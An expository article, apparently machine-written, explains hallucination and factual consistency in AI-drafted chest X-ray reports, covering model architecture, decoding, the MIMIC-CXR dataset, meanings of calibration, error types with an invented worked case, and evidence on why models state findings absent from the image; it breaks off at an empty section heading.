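# Factual consistency and hallucination in AI-generated radiology reports

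## Radiology reports, the models that write them, and three meanings of calibration

An AI-generated radiology report is a description of a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, that a model drafts and a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images) would normally check and sign. The models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Their drafts are fluent, but some sentences are wrong. A draft may report a collapsed lung when the image shows both lungs fully expanded, or call a finding "unchanged" when the model received no earlier image to compare. Researchers call both errors hallucinations. Factual consistency is agreement between a report's statements and the image, but researchers usually assess it by comparing the draft with the reference report, the one a radiologist originally wrote for the same image.

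Researchers try to find the wrong statements, keep them out of the draft, or at least warn the reader about them. Much of this work is called calibration, a word they use in several ways. Nearly all the evidence comes from chest X-rays and may not apply to CT or MRI, where a single examination can produce hundreds of images.

### What a report contains and who reads it

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format for radiology reports. The report identifies the patient and the examination, gives the relevant clinical information and describes the procedure. The findings section describes what the image shows. Where appropriate, the report also compares the image with earlier examinations, answers the referring doctor's question and names anything that limited the examination. It ends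 with the impression, a short summary that gives a specific diagnosis when possible, alternatives where appropriate, and any follow-up the radiologist suggests.

Chest X-ray reports often have three other headings that matter for AI models. Indication gives the reason for the examination, Technique lists the views, and Comparison records whether the radiologist consulted earlier studies.

Many models draft only the findings. Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023) explain in *MAIRA-1* that the impression relies heavily on the radiologist's expertise and on patient history that the image does not contain. They also note that findings differ from an ordinary image caption because a report must establish what is absent. After a doctor inserts a central venous line, for example, the ward wants to know whether there is a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), and a report of "no pneumothorax"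 can be false just as a positive finding can.

The main reader of a radiology report is the doctor who ordered the examination, and many of these doctors do not read all of it. *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,253 physicians in France about CT and MRI reports. About 60% usually read the whole report or consulted the findings in light of the conclusion, while 17.4% read only the conclusion. More than half (55.7%) copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into their own records. These percentages are rough, because only 7.4% of the physicians who received the questionnaire answered it and most respondents were under 35. *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey of 59 clinicians who work with neuroradiologists, found that 39% mainly read the impression.

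Patients read reports too. US rules require healthcare organisations to release results immediately, and the Mayo Clinic dropped its 36-hour delay in January 2022. In *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), half of the clinic's outpatients who opened their report within a day did so within 1.1 hours of release, possibly before their own doctor had seen it. Italy offers similar access through a national electronic record, according to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*.

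A wrong sentence can therefore be passed on before anyone compares it with the image again. A false positive may lead to unnecessary tests or treatment, as the review *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* notes. A false "no pneumothorax" may delay urgent care. Swapping "left" and "right" can lead to a procedure on the wrong side of the body. Radiologists also make this mistake. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found clear errors of side in 120 of 10,000 X-ray reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. The study checked each report for conflicts with the doctor's order and contradictions within its own text, but did not check the images, so it could not catch a wrong side that was consistent with both the order and the rest of the report.

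The radiologist's check does not remove the risk entirely, because treatment sometimes starts before the check. Hospitals issue preliminary reports when a patient needs immediate care, and 14.8% of the physicians in the French survey treated a preliminary report by a trainee radiologist as final. An unchecked AI draft used as a preliminary report would carry the same risk.

### How a model drafts the findings

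Earlier systems paired an image-recognition network with a separate text generator. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, 2025) describes many variants of this design. Newer systems often attach an image encoder to a large language model. Microsoft's MAIRA-1 is a well-documented example, and its successor has the same basic structure.

The software first scales and crops the X-ray to 518 × 518 pixels and divides it into a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The image encoder, a network called RAD-DINO already trained on 838,000 chest X-rays, then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its visual content.

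A language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a small network called an adapter projects each one into the numerical space that the model uses for tokens (words and pieces of words). The software then inserts the 1,369 projected vectors into the prompt, next to an instruction to describe the findings given the Indication. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence.

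The language model, in this case the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna-7B, calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the report. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a limit (150 tokens in MAIRA-1). The probability of a complete report of *N* tokens is the product of the individual steps:

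$$p(\text{report} \mid \text{image, prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{image, prompt})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position *t*. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. During training, Hyland and colleagues gave the model the radiologist's findings and adjusted its parameters to raise the probability of each actual next token. This objective counts every token equally, so writing "left" instead of "right" is one wrong token, just like a harmless difference in phrasing.

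This product is the probability of one exact wording, not the probability that the report is true. A report of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003 even if every statement in it is correct. The model also divides probability between reports with the same meaning, because "no effusion" and "the pleural spaces are clear" are different strings of tokens.

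### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

The model outputs token probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model and input give the same report each time, unless small numerical differences between computers change the result.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable report. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a report with probability 0.24, although starting with B could have produced one with probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial reports at each step.

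Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. A token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one run out of five, so repeated runs on the same image give different reports. Some differ only in wording, others in whether the patient has an effusion. Temperature, written *T*, controls how much variation there is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible token *i*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

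$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature concentrates them on the leading token, and a higher one spreads them out. Take an invented case in which a draft has reached "There is" and only three continuations are possible:

| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| "a" | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
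| "mild" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, a randomly drawn word can commit the sentence to a finding. Once the model has generated "mild", it has to continue from that word, and "mild pulmonary edema" may be the most likely continuation. A low temperature makes this rarer, but it cannot correct a model whose most probable token is already wrong. In that case, greedy decoding repeats the same false statement on every run.

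### MIMIC-CXR and what the model receives

Most of this research depends on one dataset, MIMIC-CXR. It contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 studies at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a study is one or more images with a single report. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues selected patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all their chest X-rays from those years (*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, 2019). The paper reports 65,379 patients, while the current MIMIC documentation lists 64,588. Researchers can use the data for free after completing training and signing an agreement, under the terms in *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024).

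The dataset has an official split into training, validation and test sets, which makes models easier to compare (*Automated Radiology Report Generation*, 2024). The test set has 5,159 images and 3,269 reports (*Automatic Medical Report Generation*, 2024). Hyland and colleagues kept only frontal views with a findings section, which left 2,461 images from only 285 patients, all from one hospital. The official test set also has a much higher proportion of abnormal images than the rest of the dataset (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, *MAIRA-2*, 2024), so an error rate measured on it is not an estimate of the rate in an ordinary clinic.

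The reference reports may also contain information that is unavailable to a model. The radiologists in Boston who wrote them could see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images. Before releasing the reports, Johnson and colleagues removed the segment of clinical information drawn from the hospital record, but they kept the radiologists' own text.

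The size of this gap depends on what researchers supply to the model. MAIRA-1 receives one frontal image and the Indication section. MAIRA-2 can also use a lateral (side) view, the previous frontal image with its report, and the Technique and Comparison sections. A lateral view can show a small effusion hidden behind the diaphragm, and any statement about change needs an earlier image to support it. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the lateral view and the Technique section from the trained model, its F1 score for pleural effusion (a measure that falls with both missed and false detections) dropped from 71.4 to 64.7.

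These inputs are often missing. Of the MIMIC-CXR test cases for MAIRA-2, 45.3% had a side view and 88.6% had an earlier study. Some researchers leave them out by design. *CCS* (2026), a study of how to select among candidate reports, uses only frontal views. Even papers that test the same model may give it different inputs, as *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) and *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) did with MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google.

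| Model | Tested by | Images | Text from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-1 | Hyland and colleagues | One frontal | Indication |
| MAIRA-2 | Bannur and colleagues | Frontal; lateral and earlier frontal if available | Indication, Technique, Comparison, earlier report |
| MAIRA-2 | *Reporting Practice Matters* | Frontal and lateral if available | Indication, Technique, Comparison |
| MedGemma-4B | *Reporting Practice Matters* | One frontal | Indication, Technique, Comparison |
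| MedGemma-4B | Bani-Harouni and colleagues | All chest X-rays of the study | Indication |

Hallucination rates from two papers may not be comparable if the models received different inputs. For example, a sentence about the side view may be well supported if the model was given that image, but a guess if it wasn't.

### Three meanings of calibration

"Factual calibration" has no agreed definition. Researchers use "calibration" for at least three different properties, and a method that achieves one may not improve the others.

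Confidence calibration concerns a number that accompanies a report or a sentence. If a model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to a hundred sentences, about eighty of them should be correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \hat{p} = x] = x \quad \text{for all } x \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the stated confidence and *s* is a correctness score between 0 and 1. In words, the average correctness of everything that receives confidence *x* should itself be *x*. Their correctness score comes from an automated comparison with the reference report, so "correct" here means that the radiologist's text supports the statement. Calibrated confidence could reduce wrong statements by directing the radiologist to the sentences most likely to need correction.

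Likelihood calibration concerns the probability *p*(report | image, prompt) itself. Given two candidate reports for the same image, the model should assign the higher probability to the more factual one:

$$p(\text{more factual report} \mid \text{image, prompt}) > p(\text{less factual report} \mid \text{image, prompt})$$

Only the order of the two probabilities matters, and neither has to match a rate of correctness. This kind of calibration could reduce wrong statements because decoding methods that favour probable text would then also favour factual text.

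In the remaining sense, used in conformal prediction, calibration means choosing a threshold for some score. Developers identify the model's wrong statements in held-out cases (cases not used in training), then set the threshold so that a defined error stays below a chosen rate, such as 5%. Withholding statements that score below the threshold, or sending them to a radiologist, could reduce the number of wrong statements. The limit on error holds on average over new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but it is not guaranteed for an individual patient.

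If 42% of a model's sentences are correct, the model could attach a confidence of 0.42 to every sentence and be perfectly calibrated in the first sense, yet the radiologist would not learn which sentences to check. A score can also be far too high and still rank correct statements above wrong ones. It would be a poor confidence to show a doctor, but developers could still set a useful threshold on it. Whichever property developers aim for, they first need cases in which someone has judged which statements are wrong.

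## Deciding which statements are wrong or unsupported

Researchers disagree about which errors to call hallucinations. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, include missed findings. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) excludes them and recommends a narrow definition that covers only realistic-looking abnormalities or artifacts that the reference scan shows to be false. That recommendation is for AI-generated images, but researchers who study reports disagree in the same way. An assessor should therefore label each error by type before deciding which types to count as hallucinations.

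The most basic distinction is between false statements, which the image contradicts, and unsupported statements, which nothing given to the model could justify. Alshahrani and Behzad explain a similar distinction from research on text summaries, where intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones add something that is not in it. The two distinctions don't match exactly. If a summary mentions a nodule and the source text never does, the error is extrinsic. But an X-ray shows the whole lung, so a radiology report that mentions a nodule is false if the image shows none.

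### Types of error

| Type | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Left pneumothorax" when both lungs are fully expanded | False |
| Omission | No mention of a visible fracture | Omission |
| Wrong side or location | "Right" for a left-sided finding | False |
| Wrong severity | "Large" for a small collection of fluid | False |
| Comparison with an unseen exam | "Unchanged" when the model received one image | Unsupported |
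| Invented measurement | A size in millimetres that the model could not have measured | Unsupported |
| Invented event | A note that someone phoned the physician | Unsupported |

If a draft report puts a finding on the wrong side of the body, that could count as one error or two. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which compares a draft with the reference report finding by finding, counts it as one. It pairs findings that concern the same organ and the same abnormality, then looks for differences within each pair. "Moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lung tissue) and "no pulmonary edema" also form a pair, with one error. Without pairing, each mismatch would count twice, as an omission and as an invention. *RadMatch* does count two errors if the draft places the abnormality in a different organ.

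AI-generated radiology reports have long included comparisons with exams the model never received. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) wrote in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* that all the report-writing models of the time made such comparisons. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of one model's reports contained one. The researchers started with this error because it is concrete, whereas experts often disagree about whether a disease is visible. To find it, an assessor only needs to know what the model received.

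In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call these errors temporal hallucinations. Their example is a right pneumothorax described as "new from prior exam" in a case that included no earlier exam. The pneumothorax may well be real, and only the word "new" lacks support.

A sentence that compares an image with a prior exam sometimes still contains useful information once the comparison is removed. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to edit such sentences. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). "Cardiac size is unchanged" had to be removed entirely because it does not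 indicate whether the heart is normal.

*FactCheXcker* (2024) treats invented measurements as a separate problem. To give a size in millimetres, a model needs the physical distance each pixel covers. A model that receives only a rescaled image, as MAIRA-1 does, lacks this information, so any exact size it reports is a guess.

Invented events in a generated report can be more dangerous than they look. Radiologists phone the ward about urgent results and note the call in the report. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model MedVersa added a statement about communication with a physician to its report on a patient with a pneumothorax. A reader could conclude that someone had already warned the treating doctor.

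### A worked case

Take an invented case in which the reference report reads:

> Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal. Healed fracture of the left sixth rib.

A model received one frontal X-ray, with no earlier exam, and drafted:

> Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal, unchanged from the prior exam. 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe.

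A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers, so doctors often order a CT scan or a repeat examination. The right upper lobe is the top of the right lung's three sections. A healed fracture is a broken bone that has grown back together.

Assume that the reference report is correct and that it mentions everything abnormal in the image. The labels are then:

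| Part of the report | Label | Clinically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion" | False: wrong side | Yes |
| "No pneumothorax" | Correct | |
| "Heart size is normal" | Correct | |
| "unchanged from the prior exam" | Unsupported: comparison with an unseen exam | Probably not |
| "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" | False: invented finding, with an invented measurement | Yes |
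| Healed fracture of the left sixth rib (missing from the draft) | Omission | Probably not |

The draft's four sentences contain five statements, because the sentence about the heart contains two. Two statements are correct, two are false and one is unsupported. The draft also has one omission.

If the patient had an earlier X-ray at another hospital and the heart was the same size on it, the statement would be true by luck but still unsupported. The "8 mm" does not count as a separate error here because there is no nodule to measure. If the nodule were real, the assessor would have to judge its size separately.

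### Judging against the image or the reference report

Judging the draft against the image takes a radiologist's expertise and several minutes per case. Comparing it with the reference report takes much less effort, and software can do it for thousands of reports. But this comparison gives the right answer in the worked case only because the reference is assumed to be correct and complete.

Real reference reports sometimes omit findings. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed reports that other radiologists had written for routine care and found at least one omission in 8.0% of them. If the radiologist in the worked case had overlooked a real nodule, a comparison with the reference would still count the model's correct and important finding as an invention.

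Corbière and colleagues accept this risk by treating an abnormality as absent if the reference does not mention it. They acknowledge that some "unsupported" findings may be real ones that the radiologist missed. They also tested how much this could matter on CT by comparing models with a fixed report that calls everything normal. On two datasets, the models left a greater number of significant errors than the fixed report. Even in the most favourable run, 43 to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to turn out not to be errors for the model to match the fixed report. Missing findings in the references are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the measured error rate for any single model could still be too high.

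The opposite mistake also happens. If the radiologist had an earlier X-ray and wrote "Heart size is normal, unchanged", the model's comparison would match the reference and count as correct, even though the model had no earlier X-ray to compare. Banerjee and colleagues tried to solve this by having GPT-4 remove comparisons from the reference reports in a second version of their test set. In the training reports, however, GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the mentions of earlier exams.

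Radiologists also differ in how many normal findings they mention. A draft that calls the heart normal is not wrong just because the radiologist did not mention the heart. Corbière and colleagues count an extra finding as an error only if it is abnormal, and they ignore missing statements about routine normal findings. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), another method for comparing reports, leaves out normal findings altogether.

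These rules are sensible, but both would probably miss "unchanged from the prior exam" in the worked case. Baharoon and colleagues do not assess normal findings, so they would skip the sentence, which describes a normal heart. Under the rules of Corbière and colleagues, certainty is the only way two normal statements can differ. Catching comparisons with unseen exams requires a separate check, such as the list of telltale terms that Banerjee and colleagues drew up with radiologists.

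The software that extracts findings from reports can also introduce errors. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, points out that a single "correct" or "incorrect" label may reflect the original report, the model's report and the extraction program. In the benchmark Kozłowski audited, nobody had validated this program, and it had read only the first 4,000 characters of five reports. A finding could therefore be labelled an omission even though the model mentioned it later in the report.

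### Counting all errors or only significant ones

A clinically significant error is one that could change how the patient is treated. Baharoon and colleagues turned this idea into rules with the help of chest radiologists:

- The wrong lung is significant. A different position within the same lobe is not.
- "Large" for "small" is significant. "Tiny" for "small" is not.
- For a nodule under 6 mm, a measurement error is significant if it exceeds 2 mm. For larger nodules, the limit is 4 mm.
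- Expected or harmless changes have no weight, but what is expected depends on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is normal at 75 and may need follow-up at 25.

In the worked case, the wrong side is significant under these rules, and so is the nodule, because it could lead to a CT scan for a healthy patient. The old rib fracture would rarely matter in an adult with a cough, but if the doctor had ordered the X-ray to look for signs of past injury, the fracture could be the most important finding in the image. An assessor therefore needs the Indication section as well as the two reports.

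Severity labels also vary between studies. Corbière and colleagues reserve "critical" for findings that are immediately life-threatening or that answer an urgent question. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a critical error is an internal contradiction, such as describing a structure after stating that it is absent. Two studies could therefore report the same percentage of critical errors while counting quite different kinds of error.

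Radiologists find it hard to agree on which errors are significant. Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three versions of the report for each of 100 CT studies, with up to seven inserted errors, all meant to be significant. Two radiologists independently checked each version against the original. Across all their readings, they logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% as significant.

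The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two radiologists ranked the reports. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for significant errors. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists who sorted AI-written chest X-ray reports by risk reached a weighted kappa of 0.446. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts close ratings as partial agreement.

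Counting only clinically significant errors makes the error rate more relevant to patients but less reproducible. It is better to record all errors, mark the significant ones and publish both totals.

### Counting by sentence or by report

Sharma and colleagues show that the error rate depends heavily on whether one counts sentences or whole reports. Nine radiologists reviewed reports for 600 chest X-ray studies, three per study, without knowing which reports came from the model MAIRA-X. They found errors in 2.6% of the model's sentences, but 20.6% of its reports needed at least one change and 4.6% had a critical error. Of the reports written by radiologists, 15.5% needed a change and 3.0% had a critical error.

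The gap between sentences and reports is mostly arithmetic. If each sentence has probability *e* of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the probability that a report of *n* sentences contains at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With a per-sentence error rate of *e* = 0.026 and independent errors, 23% of ten-sentence reports would contain at least one error. Errors may cluster in difficult cases, which would lower this share. A model that writes longer reports can have a higher share of reports with errors even if each sentence is just as reliable.

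Sentence counts also miss omissions, because an omitted finding has no sentence in the draft to mark. Among the MAIRA-X reports, 12.7% had an omission and 12.3% had an error in an existing sentence. A system that shows doctors only its safest sentences could improve its sentence error rate while leaving out more findings.

The worked case gives very different results depending on the rule:

| What the assessor counts | Items that count | Result |
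|---|---|---|
| All errors, including omissions | Side, comparison, nodule, rib fracture | 4 errors |
| Clinically significant errors | Side, nodule | 2 errors |
| False or unsupported statements | Side, comparison, nodule | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Sentences with such a statement | Effusion, heart and nodule sentences | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Reports with such a statement | The whole draft | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Invented abnormal findings only | Nodule | 1 error |

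### What a hallucination rate of 74.4% measured

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues found hallucinations in 74.4% of assessments (1,875 of 2,520). They tested one biomedical model, LLaVA-Med-v1.5, and six general-purpose systems: Claude Sonnet 3.7, ChatGPT-4o, Google Vision AI, Gemini 2.0, LLaVA-1.6 and Perplexity AI. The researchers accessed them between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

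The test used 180 images, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. From each examination, two radiologists had picked a single image that clearly showed the disease. The researchers asked each model for the most likely diagnosis, once with the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists then checked the answers against the images. An answer counted as a hallucination if it included any finding that the image did not show, or if it misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body.

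Nearly all the hallucinations were fabricated findings. Only 117 answers (4.6%) misidentified the scan or body part, and fabricated findings alone totaled 1,875, the same as the total for all hallucinations. The hallucination rate ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI. For X-rays it was 73.9%.

For the answers without patient information, the paper reports 1,026 of 1,260 as both 83.5% and 81.4%. The counts for the seven models in its table add up to 1,026, so 81.4% is correct. With patient information, the rate fell to 67.4% (849 of 1,260).

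The three-quarters figure counts whole answers, so an answer with one fabricated finding counted as much as an answer with five, and the figure is not the share of findings in AI-written reports that are false. Severity and omissions did not affect the count. The task also differed from writing a report. The models had to name a diagnosis from one image and, in the version with patient information, the finding that led to it. A model with the wrong diagnosis could easily invent a finding to fit.

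Other definitions lead to rates that are not comparable. Lim and colleagues, who studied emergency patients, counted only content that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, so a false pneumothorax would not count. In the worked case, their definition would include the comparison and the "8 mm", but not the nodule or the wrong side. The definition used by von der Stück and colleagues would include the nodule and probably exclude the comparison. Neither definition is a stricter version of the other, so converting one rate into the other would require labelling the reports again.

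### Uncertain wording

Suppose the draft had included "possible 8 mm nodule". Under the labelling guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which were written for general image descriptions, assessors ignore expressions of uncertainty and judge the underlying claim, so the nodule would still be an error. This prevents a model from avoiding errors by adding "possible" to every sentence.

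Uncertainty is often the correct answer in radiology. A hazy area at the base of a lung may be infection or atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), and one X-ray may not show which. If the radiologist wrote "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" and the model wrote "pneumonia", the model's statement is unsupported even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. Expressing doubt about a clear finding can be worse, because a doctor who reads "possible pneumothorax" may wait for another image when the pneumothorax is obvious and needs treatment now.

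Corbière and colleagues therefore grade certainty separately from the finding, except that they count a critical finding in the reference as wrong if the draft hedges on it at all. In their CT reports, certainty errors and invented findings were among the most common errors that radiologists logged.

Software often reduces these distinctions to a few labels. The program in Kozłowski's audit sorted each finding in the model's report into positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. To calculate an error rate, researchers must decide whether to count "uncertain" findings as positive, count them as negative or exclude them. This choice can change the rate, so they should state it.

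### When radiologists disagree

Some labels are uncertain because the image is ambiguous. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compared each radiologist's findings with the majority opinion. Agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.7 for nine findings but only 0.484 for airspace opacity, the hazy or white areas that may indicate pneumonia. Radiologists could therefore disagree about whether a draft that mentions an opacity is correct.

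Agreement also tends to be weaker on positive findings. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. All five saw atelectasis in 32 of them and ruled it out in 200. At least one radiologist disagreed with the others on the remaining 268.

A majority vote hides disagreement among radiologists. If three radiologists see no atelectasis and two do, the vote counts a report of atelectasis as false, just like a report of a pneumothorax that nobody can see. The worked case avoids this problem by assumption, but a real test set should keep each radiologist's label. Researchers can then calculate the error rate for all findings and again for only those on which the radiologists agreed. If most of a model's errors disappear in the second calculation, the model mainly fails where the radiologists were divided.

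## Why the models state findings that are not in the image

A report-writing model draws on the image and on patterns learned from its training reports. Many false and unsupported statements appear when those patterns outweigh the image. Researchers have tested some of the suspected causes by changing them and measuring whether the output changes. The best evidence from these tests concerns the training text and the prompt. The claim that image encoders and decoding methods also contribute is based mostly on indirect measurements and argument.

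### Removing or swapping the image

Removing the image tests whether a model uses it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from 2025 about images without attaching any. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a nonexistent chest X-ray, and it diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result. On six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the visual input, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model uses the image.

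In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a certain finding. For these, they repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. If the first X-ray showed an effusion and the second did not, a correct "yes" should have become "no". Four systems changed only 48 to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer changed. They also changed 18 to 26% when the right answer stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the X-ray.

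Writing a report is a different task from answering yes or no. Patel and Liu (2026), in *BrainDiff*, ran a swap test on a model that compares two brain MRI studies of the same patient and writes a report on what changed. The model normally receives the radiologist's earlier report as well. The score measures how well the clinical terms and the relations between them match the reference report, from 0 to 1:

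| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans |
|---|---|---|
| With the earlier report | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Without the earlier report | 0.260 | 0.206 |

When the prompt included the earlier report, the correct scans added only 0.039 to the score, about a tenth of the total. Another patient's reference report scored 0.247, so much of the rest comes from wording that most reports share. The test probably understates the value of the scans, because GPT-5.4 wrote each reference report from two radiologist reports, and the model had received one of them.

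A CT model in *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) learned to write reports from short text cues about the likely findings, with no image tokens. It did well on standard report scores but struggled to place findings in the right part of the lung. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), researchers gave several report generators an all-black image. One of them, RGRG, which locates parts of the anatomy before writing about them, detected ten regions in the black image and kept all ten for the report. This single example doesn't show how often such failures occur.

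### Training rewards the usual sentence

These tests show that a model can write a plausible report without using the right image. This is partly because training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the radiologist's next token, whether that probability came from the image or from the usual wording of reports. If most reports contain "no pneumothorax", a model can predict the phrase well without any image.

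Much of a radiology report is routine. Patel and Liu classed 45.1% of the tokens in their single-study brain MRI reports as standard phrases about normal anatomy. In the chest CT reports used in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026), about 90% of tokens described normal anatomy. When the researchers trained their model on full reports, its F1 score for 18 abnormalities peaked early, at 0.304 in the best such run, then fell to about 0.15 as the model came to produce fluent descriptions of normal anatomy. When they trained it only on text about abnormal findings, F1 reached 0.427 and did not collapse. This is direct evidence that routine text can lead a model to neglect the image, although it comes from one model and one dataset.

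The researchers then set the image tokens to zero in 304 cases. Precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, fell from 0.408 to 0.114 because the model listed abnormalities indiscriminately. With image tokens from another patient's scan, precision was 0.204. A model that relies on learned wording can therefore invent diseases as well as give false reassurance.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when the image contains some evidence. Suppose a draft already says that the heart is enlarged, and 70% of the training reports with an enlarged heart also mention pulmonary edema. The image weakly suggests that there is no edema: its appearance is twice as common in patients without edema as in patients with it. Bayes' rule combines the two using odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

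$$\text{odds after the image} = \text{odds before the image} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the appearance with the finding divided by its frequency without it, which here is 1/2. The odds are 0.7/0.3 × 1/2 = 1.17, or a probability of 54%. "There is pulmonary edema" remains the more probable sentence, even though the image is evidence against edema.

| Finding | Probability from the text | Likelihood ratio from the image | Combined probability |
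|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, enlarged heart already mentioned | 70% | 1/2 | 54% |
| Edema, enlarged heart not mentioned | 20% | 1/2 | 11% |
| Edema, enlarged heart already mentioned | 70% | 1/20 | 10% |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 10 | 17% |

Strong evidence in the image overrides the text, but when the evidence is weak, the model follows the text. Weighing the two this way can also make the model miss a rare finding. Even if an appearance is ten times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without, "no pneumothorax" is still more likely to be correct if pneumothorax is rare enough.

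A model does not carry out this calculation explicitly. Relying on the text is sometimes reasonable, since heart failure causes both an enlarged heart and edema, and radiologists also look for one when they see the other. But "there is pulmonary edema" would be false for 46% of the patients in the first row, and a reader could not tell that from the sentence.

In *CWCD*, Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) propose that models invent edema in this way and that the problem grows as the report gets longer. They ran the report generator LLaVA-Rad on 100 X-rays and measured its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. As the report grew, attention to the image fell and attention to the text rose. Part of that shift may occur simply because a longer report contains more text to attend to. The measurement fits their explanation, but they present the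 link to invented edema as a hypothesis.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* reports that its model had higher precision for findings that were more common in the training data. Common findings may also be easier to see, so this correlation does not prove that frequency was the cause.

### Training reports mention things the image cannot show

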